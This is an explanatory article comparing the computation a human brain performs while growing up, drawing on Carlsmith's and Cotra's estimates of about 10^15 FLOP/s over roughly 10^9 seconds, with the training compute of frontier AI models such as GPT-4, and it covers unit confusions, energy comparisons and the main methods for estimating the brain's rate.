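# Human lifetime learning compute compared with the training compute of frontier AI models

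## What is being compared, and in what units

Comparisons of human learning with the training of AI models usually count arithmetic operations. A model's *training compute* is the number of additions and multiplications that computers carry out in its final training run. The corresponding figure for a person is the *lifetime total*, which is a *brain rate* multiplied by a *learning span*. The brain rate is the number of operations per second that a computer would need to do what a human brain does, given the right software. The learning span is the number of seconds of life that count as the brain's training.

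The best-known version of the calculation comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long forecast of "transformative AI". She took a brain rate of 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and a learning span of 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The *compute ratio* is a model's training compute divided by the lifetime total, which is the computation a person does while growing up. On these central estimates, the ratio for GPT-4 is about 20. For Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is about 500.

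*Frontier models*, those among the most capable at their release, have used more computation in training than a human brain uses in childhood, so the gap is not due to machines having too little computation. People find it striking that the brain seems to learn a great deal from comparatively few operations. But which total is larger depends on the brain's rate of computation. If the true rate were 10^17 FLOP/s, the lifetime total would be 10^26 FLOP, more than GPT-4's. The ratio also counts only operations, so it doesn't account for GPT-4 and a 32-year-old having learned different things.

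### Totals, rates and powers of ten

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in a format resembling scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures how fast a machine does it. Multiplying the rate by the time gives the total. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, converts a brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year. At that rate, 32 years comes to about 10^24 FLOP.

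The abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either a total number of operations or a number of operations per second, so *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends dropping it. In *When will digital compute match the human brain*, an online discussion, one participant compared GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a very high estimate of the brain's rate, 10^21 FLOP/s, and concluded that GPT-4 had already passed the brain's threshold. Another participant replied that this compared a training total with a running speed. A machine running at 10^21 FLOP/s would complete GPT-4's training in 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours.

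Because the numbers are so large, and some of them so uncertain, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns ten into that number, so it is 24 for 10^24 and about 25.3 for GPT-4's training compute. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction. Cotra's calculation becomes 15 + 9 = 24, and GPT-4 exceeds the lifetime total by 25.3 − 24 = 1.3 orders of magnitude. Logarithms also make it easier to see which assumptions matter. Ending the learning span at 18 years instead of 32 lowers the lifetime total by only a quarter of an order of magnitude, whereas published estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by several orders of magnitude.

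### What the operations stand for

Brains process signals through neurons and synapses, not by adding or multiplying floating-point numbers. A neuron is a cell that sends signals to other cells as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A synapse is the junction through which a spike in one neuron makes another neuron more or less likely to spike. Much of learning consists of lasting changes in the strength of synapses.

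*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that any FLOP/s figure for the brain is a translation of its activity into computer operations. The translation is awkward because the exact timing of signals and a neuron's chemical surroundings can both affect what the neuron does. That paper and Cotra's both rely on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who surveyed the existing estimates in 2020 and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

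The lifetime total is an amount of computation that would probably be enough for a computer to stand in for a brain for 32 years. A more efficient program might need less. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the survey, Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. If you can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, you know that many will suffice, but a better design might need fewer. There is also no single number of bricks that is "equivalent" to the steel bridge until someone specifies in what respect.

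Operations can be counted more directly in AI models than in brains, because a model's operations are arithmetic. A language model's parameters are adjustable numbers, loosely analogous to the strengths of synapses. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour attempts that score well.

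A standard rule puts the compute of pretraining at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six consists of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this rule and extends it to reinforcement learning, where the count must also include the operations the model uses to generate its attempts and those a reference model uses to evaluate them. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

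### Learning, running and energy

Popular comparisons of brains and AI tend to confuse the total operations needed to learn, the operations per second needed to run after learning, and the energy used in either activity. The same model can compare very differently with the brain depending on which measure is used.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists the training compute of language models including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The rule above gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training, close to the human lifetime total. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) puts the pace of human conversation at about 200 words a minute and counts two tokens to a word. To produce text at that pace, at two operations per active parameter per token, Trinity Large needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which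 is thousands of times less than a brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Neither figure measures whether the model can do what a person can.

Cotra compares the brain's rate of computation to the energy an artefact consumes in use, and the lifetime total to the energy used to manufacture it. A car's fuel consumption is a poor guide to the energy needed to build the car.

Comparing actual energy use requires a further conversion, because the energy used per operation depends on the hardware. If engineers double a chip's efficiency, the same training run uses half the electricity but the same number of FLOP. People can also confuse totals with rates when comparing energy use. A joule is an amount of energy, while a watt is a rate of one joule per second. *No human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, another LessWrong post, criticizes people for comparing the energy needed to train a large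 model with the power needed to run a waking brain, since the two quantities have different units.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared humans with AI on both learning and running when an interviewer asked him about AI's use of electricity in February 2026. On learning, he said that it also takes "a lot of energy to train a human", counting some 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (2026). He then argued that the fair comparison was of running, meaning the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and thought that AI had probably caught up. In 2025 Altman had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A brain that draws 20 watts uses that much in about a minute, so on this figure the person uses less energy only if they answer in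 less time than that.

Olin-Ammentorp makes both kinds of energy comparison more carefully, and finds that language models can use less energy than the brain to produce words, but that leading models use more than a person to learn. The paper divides the brain's 20 watts by the rate of human speech to get about 6 joules per word. Language models on current Nvidia chips use less than that if each chip serves many requests at once, which spreads out the energy needed to move parameters in and out of memory. For learning, the paper counts the power of the entire body, about 100 watts, and estimates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Leading models are many times larger, so Olin-Ammentorp concludes that an extreme divide remains between human learning and AI training.

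The 25-year figure measures energy, not operations, so it does not contradict the ratio of 20 for GPT-4 or imply that a person's upbringing amounts to the training of a fairly small model. At 100 watts, a person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, four-fifths of it in the body outside the brain. Olin-Ammentorp includes the body because it may help gather the information from which a person learns. That is reasonable in an energy budget, but the lifetime total of operations covers only the brain. Counting only the brain's energy would cut the human side to about 4 megawatt-hours without changing the number of operations.

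The model side of the comparison is even less precise, because a model's size does not fix the number of operations in its training. In *UberWeb's* table, the training compute of two models with 8 billion parameters differs by a factor of about 36, from 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the one trained on 1 trillion tokens to 1.7 × 10^24 for the one trained on 36 trillion. Over the same range of tokens, a model with 10 billion parameters would take between 6 × 10^22 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 25 years would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the training compute of a 10-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from one-thirteenth of the human figure to nearly three times that figure.

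| Comparison | Human figure | AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to learn | 10^24 FLOP over 32 years | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) |
| Operations per second to run | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s (Trinity Large at talking speed) |
| Energy to learn | 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years, whole body | About the same (a 10-billion-parameter model) |
| Energy to run | 6 joules per word | Less than 6 joules per word, with many requests at once |

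The right comparison depends on the question. Olin-Ammentorp writes about neuromorphic engineering, the design of hardware modeled on nervous systems, so joules are the natural unit there. Operations are a better unit for measuring how efficiently a learning method turns computation into ability, because the number of operations does not depend on the chip.

### From running speed to a training total

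Older comparisons estimated the computing speed needed to match a working brain, rather than the total computation needed for learning. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, whose work he thought a computer could match with a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, and he predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. Moravec, a roboticist, considered learning separately. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the training once and copy the results into every machine.

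The computing speed needed to run such a system is weak evidence of when anyone could build it. Carlsmith notes in the summary for Open Philanthropy that machine learning developers need enough hardware to train a system as well as to run it, and training means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself during training.

Cotra's report took up that problem by multiplying the brain rate by a billion seconds, which converts a rate of computation into a total for training. She treated the result as one of several biological guides to how much computation transformative AI might require, though she doubted this one. When she wrote, AI training runs still used less computation than the lifetime total. The most compute-intensive run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and used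 about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of that total. Four years later, GPT-4 exceeded the total by a factor of 20.

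## How many operations per second the brain performs

The usual figure for the brain's rate of computation, 10^15 FLOP/s, comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. No instrument measures the rate directly, so Carlsmith estimated it from the signals that pass between brain cells, machines that already do part of the brain's work, the energy the brain uses, and how fast information moves within it. He warns that his calculations are back-of-the-envelope and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the rate.

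### What the brain rate measures

Carlsmith counts a rate as high enough if it would let a suitably programmed computer perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. One example is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as the average referee's. He defines tasks by their inputs and outputs, so the program can work in any way and need not be conscious. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. He also ignores differences between people. Normal brains differ in size by up to a factor of two, which matters little when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

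This standard is much easier to meet than a full simulation. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings in software. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists some of their figures: 10^18 FLOP/s to emulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 to include the electrical behaviour of the cells in detail, and 10^25 to include their metabolism. They estimated 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules.

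Most molecular activity does not affect whether a person answers a question correctly. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the answer only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out or summarize the rest. He calls the resulting calculation the mechanistic method and trusts it more than the other methods.

### Counting spikes at synapses

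The core of the mechanistic method is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOP per arriving spike

The human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons. Most estimates put the average number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000, which implies a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power used averages that high. Recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

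Energy supply sets a firmer limit on firing rates, because every spike uses energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose every assumption to minimize the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith gives most weight to this kind of evidence and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

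For the last factor, the simplest model needs one operation, an addition. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The addition need not be very precise, since studies suggest that each synapse stores only a few bits of information. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

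Real synapses are more complicated than this. They release chemical messengers with some randomness, and the current they let through rises and decays over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per spike for that rise and decay. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for other details the simple model misses.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
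| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Result | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |

The result spans four orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for one, uncertainty about the firing rate for another, and uncertainty about the FLOP per spike for the other two. The FLOP per spike depends on a judgement about how much biological detail matters, so better counts of synapses and spikes would still leave a range of two orders of magnitude. The usual figure of 10^15 is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

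Many earlier authors used the same multiplication and got results between about 10^12 and 10^17, in various units of computation. Their results differ mainly because they assumed different numbers of synapses and different firing rates. They all assumed that computation happens mostly when spikes reach synapses, so their rough agreement is not evidence for this.

### Firing, learning and other signals

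Besides the effect of each spike at a synapse, the brain's work includes each neuron combining its inputs and either firing or not. In a typical computer model, these neuron updates are roughly as numerous as the spikes arriving at synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of at least 1,000, but the model updates every neuron 1,000 times a second or more, while the average synapse receives at most one spike per second.

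The number of operations per second depends on the model of the neuron. Artificial neural networks often use a simple rule that outputs the sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Applying that rule to 10^11 neurons every 10 milliseconds takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks running the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron is probably more than the task requires, and uses it as his upper figure.

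A lifetime total must also cover learning, and neuroscientists do not know how the brain learns. Most of the candidate mechanisms that Carlsmith examined take little compute. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, takes about as much compute as running the network, so it roughly doubles the total, though the usual count for language models implies a tripling. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse contains several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30.

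Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, but notes that the true figure could be negligible. Growing a new synapse takes far longer than sending a spike across an existing one, and rare events add little to a rate per second. Lennie attributes more than half of the cortex's energy to ordinary signalling, so if energy use roughly follows computation, learning should less than double the total. But energy use may not follow computation so closely, and Carlsmith regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also be adjusting its ion channels, which let charged particles through a neuron's membrane and are far more numerous than synapses.

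The brain has other means of signalling. Some neurons release larger molecules that drift through the tissue and affect groups of cells, but it can take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, influence synapses and in zebrafish help to switch behaviour when an action isn't working. There are about as many glia as neurons, and by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith concludes that these signals probably matter to what the brain can do without adding much to the number of operations it performs per second.

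He is less sure about electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from cell to cell. They are thought to be rare, but a model might have to update them at every time-step. With one-millisecond steps, they would need less compute than chemical synapses only if they were about 1,000 times rarer.

Adding the estimates for synapses, firing and learning would give about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith leaves the range at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs aren't precise enough to justify including the factor of three.

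### Sparse and dense operations

The synapse calculation counts an operation only when a spike arrives. The usual formula for a language model's training compute counts a multiplication for every active parameter on every token, even when the number multiplied is zero. The two totals may therefore not be in the same unit.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong, estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 sparse synaptic operations per second and treats this as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 dense FLOP/s. This conversion makes the estimate of lifetime compute 100 times larger.

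Such a factor could come from a simulation that updates every synapse at every time-step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^14 synapses and 100 steps per second, it would perform 10^16 operations per second. If each synapse receives one spike per second, only one update in 100 processes a spike. But the choice of 100 steps is arbitrary. Many simulations use millisecond steps, which would raise the factor to 1,000, or to 10,000 if the firing rate were 0.1 spikes per second. For Carlsmith's range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, millisecond steps give 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complexity.

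A simulation does not have to update every synapse at every time-step. IBM researchers led by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, for instance, updated neurons at every time-step in their 2009 simulation but synapses only when spikes arrived. Carlsmith treats idle updates as an engineering problem with present hardware, not as part of what the brain accomplishes. His definition of the brain rate assumes the right software, so it excludes them.

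Researchers count only a language model's active parameters when they estimate its training compute, which is another reason to doubt a factor of 100. Counting all of Trinity Large's parameters would multiply its estimated training compute by about 30. A consistent comparison would leave idle synapses out of the brain's count as well.

Some correction may still be fair, because even the active part of a model does many multiplications by zero. According to a white paper by the chipmaker Cerebras, which Carlsmith cites, 50% to 98% of the multiplications in deep learning are wasted. The dense count would then be 2 to 50 times the number of useful operations. That justifies a correction factor that is smaller than Cannell's and varies from network to network.

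A large conversion might also be justified if a sparse network achieves more per operation than a dense one, because it uses operations only where they are needed. The factor would then measure how useful each operation is, which cannot be determined by counting zeros. Measuring it would require training sparse and dense networks to the same level of performance and comparing the operations each needed. So Cannell's 10^16 is a reasonable estimate of the operations per second needed to run a brain-like network on hardware that cannot skip zeros, but it is weak evidence that the brain does 100 times more computation than a count of its spikes would indicate. It also falls within Carlsmith's range, which already allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for other reasons. Applying the conversion to Carlsmith's upper figures would therefore require a separate reason for each factor of 100.

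### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter. The retina is the classic example because scientists know what goes into it and can record what comes out.

Moravec estimated that the retina performs a billion calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and movement. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain, and he allowed each fibre ten detections a second, at 100 calculations per detection. Carlsmith scales this estimate up to the whole brain in several ways, including by number of neurons and number of synapses. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The resulting estimates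 for the whole brain range from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second, depending on the measure.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It adapts to changes in light, anticipates the path of moving objects, and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes that the retina's output cells produce in response to natural images, and these networks require far more computation than he estimated. Scaled up to the whole retina, two such models need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain gives a range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

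These higher figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up their networks. In one of the two models, most of the computation happens in layers that all the predicted cells share, so predicting more cells lowers the computation per cell. The network uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts a dozen or so cells, as in a typical experiment, and about 10^7 if it predicts 2,500. That choice alone changes the estimate for the brain by a factor of 200, and Carlsmith says he has no clear way to decide which number of cells to use. He treats the networks as weak evidence that his range is too low.

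For the visual cortex, he starts from EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the brain does comparable work, and how much larger the program would have to be to match human vision fully, since people recognize far more kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. In his middle case, the program must be 100 times larger and the work occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

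(10^10 FLOP/s × 100) ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

His other guesses extend the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. That is close to the mechanistic range, but he admits to making up several of the inputs. It is also hard to say what fraction of the visual cortex a single task uses, because the cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and its neurons do not divide neatly by task.

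### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a way to cap the brain rate without knowing how the brain works. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. The formula is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

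20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary arithmetic operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a computer using as much power as the brain could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 500 bits in the intermediate steps, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

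The argument has a gap because the limit applies only to erasing bits. In theory, a computer can perform almost any calculation while erasing very few bits if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain computed this way, matching it could take more FLOP/s than the limit allows.

Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith asked thought it very unlikely that the brain relies on reversible computing. Reversible computing requires extremely precise parts that lose almost no energy, while the brain is warm and noisy and relies on diffusing chemicals. A single spike in the cortex releases more than 10 billion times the energy of erasing one bit. The brain's cells get their energy by splitting at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second in total. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at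 least ten of these molecules to do the useful work of one FLOP. That would cap the brain's rate at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Cannell also uses heat to argue that the brain's rate cannot be very high, but heat alone sets only a loose upper limit. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second and the brain uses 20 watts, each arrival uses about 2 × 10^-13 joules, some 70 million times the minimum that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. Lowering the limit to near 10^14 or 10^15 operations per second requires showing that cells need most of this energy to send reliable signals over a distance. That is a claim about biology and does not follow from Landauer's principle.

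The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano roughly estimates that the brain moves information more slowly than the V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, over both short and long distances. If evolution and Nvidia's engineers balanced communication and computation in similar ways, the brain should perform no more FLOP/s than the chip. The same reasoning applied to memory gives a higher estimate of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the combined capacity of the 3,000 to 30,000 V100s needed to hold the brain's memory at one byte per synapse. AI Impacts used a standard test of how quickly supercomputers search a network and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these estimates closely and gives them little weight.

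| Method | Basis | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes at synapses, neuron models, learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Deep networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | Erasing bits on 20 watts | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with chips and supercomputers | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

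### Whether single neurons are deep networks

The synapse calculation would be far too low if each neuron did something much more complicated than adding up its inputs. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They trained networks to predict the voltage and spikes, to the millisecond, of a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each.

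Carlsmith calculates that this network needs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons required that much, the brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the usual figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

He takes the result as a sign that simple models may be missing something, but gives several reasons not to adopt the number. Beniaguev's team described the size of the network as an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one. The team also required a very exact match, and nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on such precision. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty comes from one feature of the cell, which might have a simpler description.

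A neuron also can't necessarily do everything that a network imitating it can do, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev's team proposed getting around this objection by teaching a living neuron a task that needs a network of that size, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a much higher estimate of the brain's operations per second. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

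Multiplying by 10^11 is also doubtful, because about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses. Applying the figure only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Even at that rate, the brain would have to perform more than one FLOP for every molecule of ATP it splits, whereas Christiano expects one FLOP to take at least ten molecules. Either the energy argument is wrong by a factor of more than ten, or the imitating network does a lot of computation that the neuron doesn't.

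Any hidden complexity in a neuron would lie largely in its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and one set of recordings in live animals found these to be five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of the dendrites limits how much computation they can add. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a rule that takes 10 FLOP would use 1,010 FLOP in total. If the inputs were instead divided among ten branches, each of which added up 100 inputs and applied the same rule before passing on the result, the total would rise only to 1,120. Because the branches of a tree cannot outnumber its tips, the total can never grow by more than a factor of about 11.

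But this argument depends on the model already performing operations for every input at every step. The synapse calculation counts operations only when spikes arrive, so its starting total is much lower. If the branches need updating every millisecond, adding 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply that total by a similar factor. Simple models of dendrites suggest that simulating a neuron may not require that many branches. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a small two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the firing of a detailed model neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer.

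Precise timing could also raise the number of operations per second. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other. If the whole brain depended on timing that precise, simulations would need much shorter time steps. But this precision might be limited to a few circuits, or come from combining many less precise signals.

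### Reasons to expect a lower rate

Counting parts can also greatly overstate how much computation a machine does. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the mechanistic method to the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real speed. The estimate is too high because each FLOP takes many transistors working together. If synapses are more like transistors than like arithmetic units, the brain's rate could be far below 10^13 FLOP/s.

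Someone who doesn't know how a machine works could also make the opposite mistake, counting parts that are too large and missing the computation inside them. The analogy with transistors shows how large the error could be, but not which level of the brain is the right one to count.

Recordings from groups of neurons give more direct evidence that the brain's computation can be simplified. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity tends to follow patterns that about ten variables can describe. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may average the activity of many of them to represent one quantity reliably. A digital computer doesn't have this noise, so it could store the quantity once. Carlsmith says he would investigate this possibility first if he had more time, because it might greatly reduce the estimate.

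Some small circuits also seem to tolerate changes in their details. About 30 neurons control the rhythm of a crab's stomach, and simulations with very different cell properties and synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm. This suggests a model can reproduce the important behaviour without copying each cell exactly. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that the biological details help the circuit switch smoothly between rhythms, and most models fail to reproduce these smooth transitions.

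Excluding whole brain regions would lower the estimate only modestly. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some people born without one have only mild difficulties. But it makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and tasks such as surgery or calligraphy probably depend on it. Even if the cerebellum performed 80% of the brain's computation, excluding it would lower the rate by less than one order of magnitude.

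### How sure the estimates are

Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, but the chance that it is too low could still be nearly 50%. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. In an appendix, he again gives a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for models that resemble the brain fairly closely, of the kind the synapse calculation describes.

In his shorter account for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith says he finds the arguments for a rate below his main range more convincing than those for a rate above it. He adds that this may be partly because it is easier to show that a certain amount of computation is enough than to show that nothing less would do. He also suspects that his choice of experts favoured people who expect low figures. Some experts start from the brain's full biological complexity and want proof that a model can leave something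 out, while others start from simple models and want proof that more detail is needed. Present evidence is not enough to prove either.

Work on simpler systems shows that estimates of the brain's computation are still hard to check. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every transistor. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

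*GATE* and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* both use a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but the second relies on Carlsmith, so it does not independently support his estimate. For calculating the lifetime total, 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable central value, but 10^14 or 10^16 would fit the evidence almost as well, and 10^13 and 10^17 are still plausible.

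## What counts as a lifetime of learning

Calculating a lifetime total from the brain's compute rate requires choosing which seconds of life to count. A year lasts about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so 5 years is 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, 18 years is 5.7 × 10^8 and 30 years is 9.5 × 10^8. The table multiplies these spans by Carlsmith's central rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and by rates ten times lower and higher.

| Learning span | At 10^14 FLOP/s | At 10^15 FLOP/s | At 10^16 FLOP/s |
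|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 18 years | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 years | 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The usual range of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP is the bottom row of the table, rounded up slightly. Stopping at age 5 instead of age 30 lowers a total by only a factor of six, less than moving one column to the left does.

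### Choosing the seconds

Cotra estimated that an intelligent person takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) on average to go from infancy to peak productivity. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that is much longer than necessary. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that even they did not spend all of that time learning efficiently. Counting only the first 15 years would roughly halve the total. Byrnes expects the correction to be less than one order of magnitude.

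The right end point depends on the ability being compared. A five-year-old can hold a conversation, recognize thousands of objects and cross a cluttered room, so the top row of the table is a fair count for those skills. But few five-year-olds can read a contract or debug a program. Except in comparisons with prodigies, a span of 18 to 30 years makes more sense for the professional work people now expect of frontier models.

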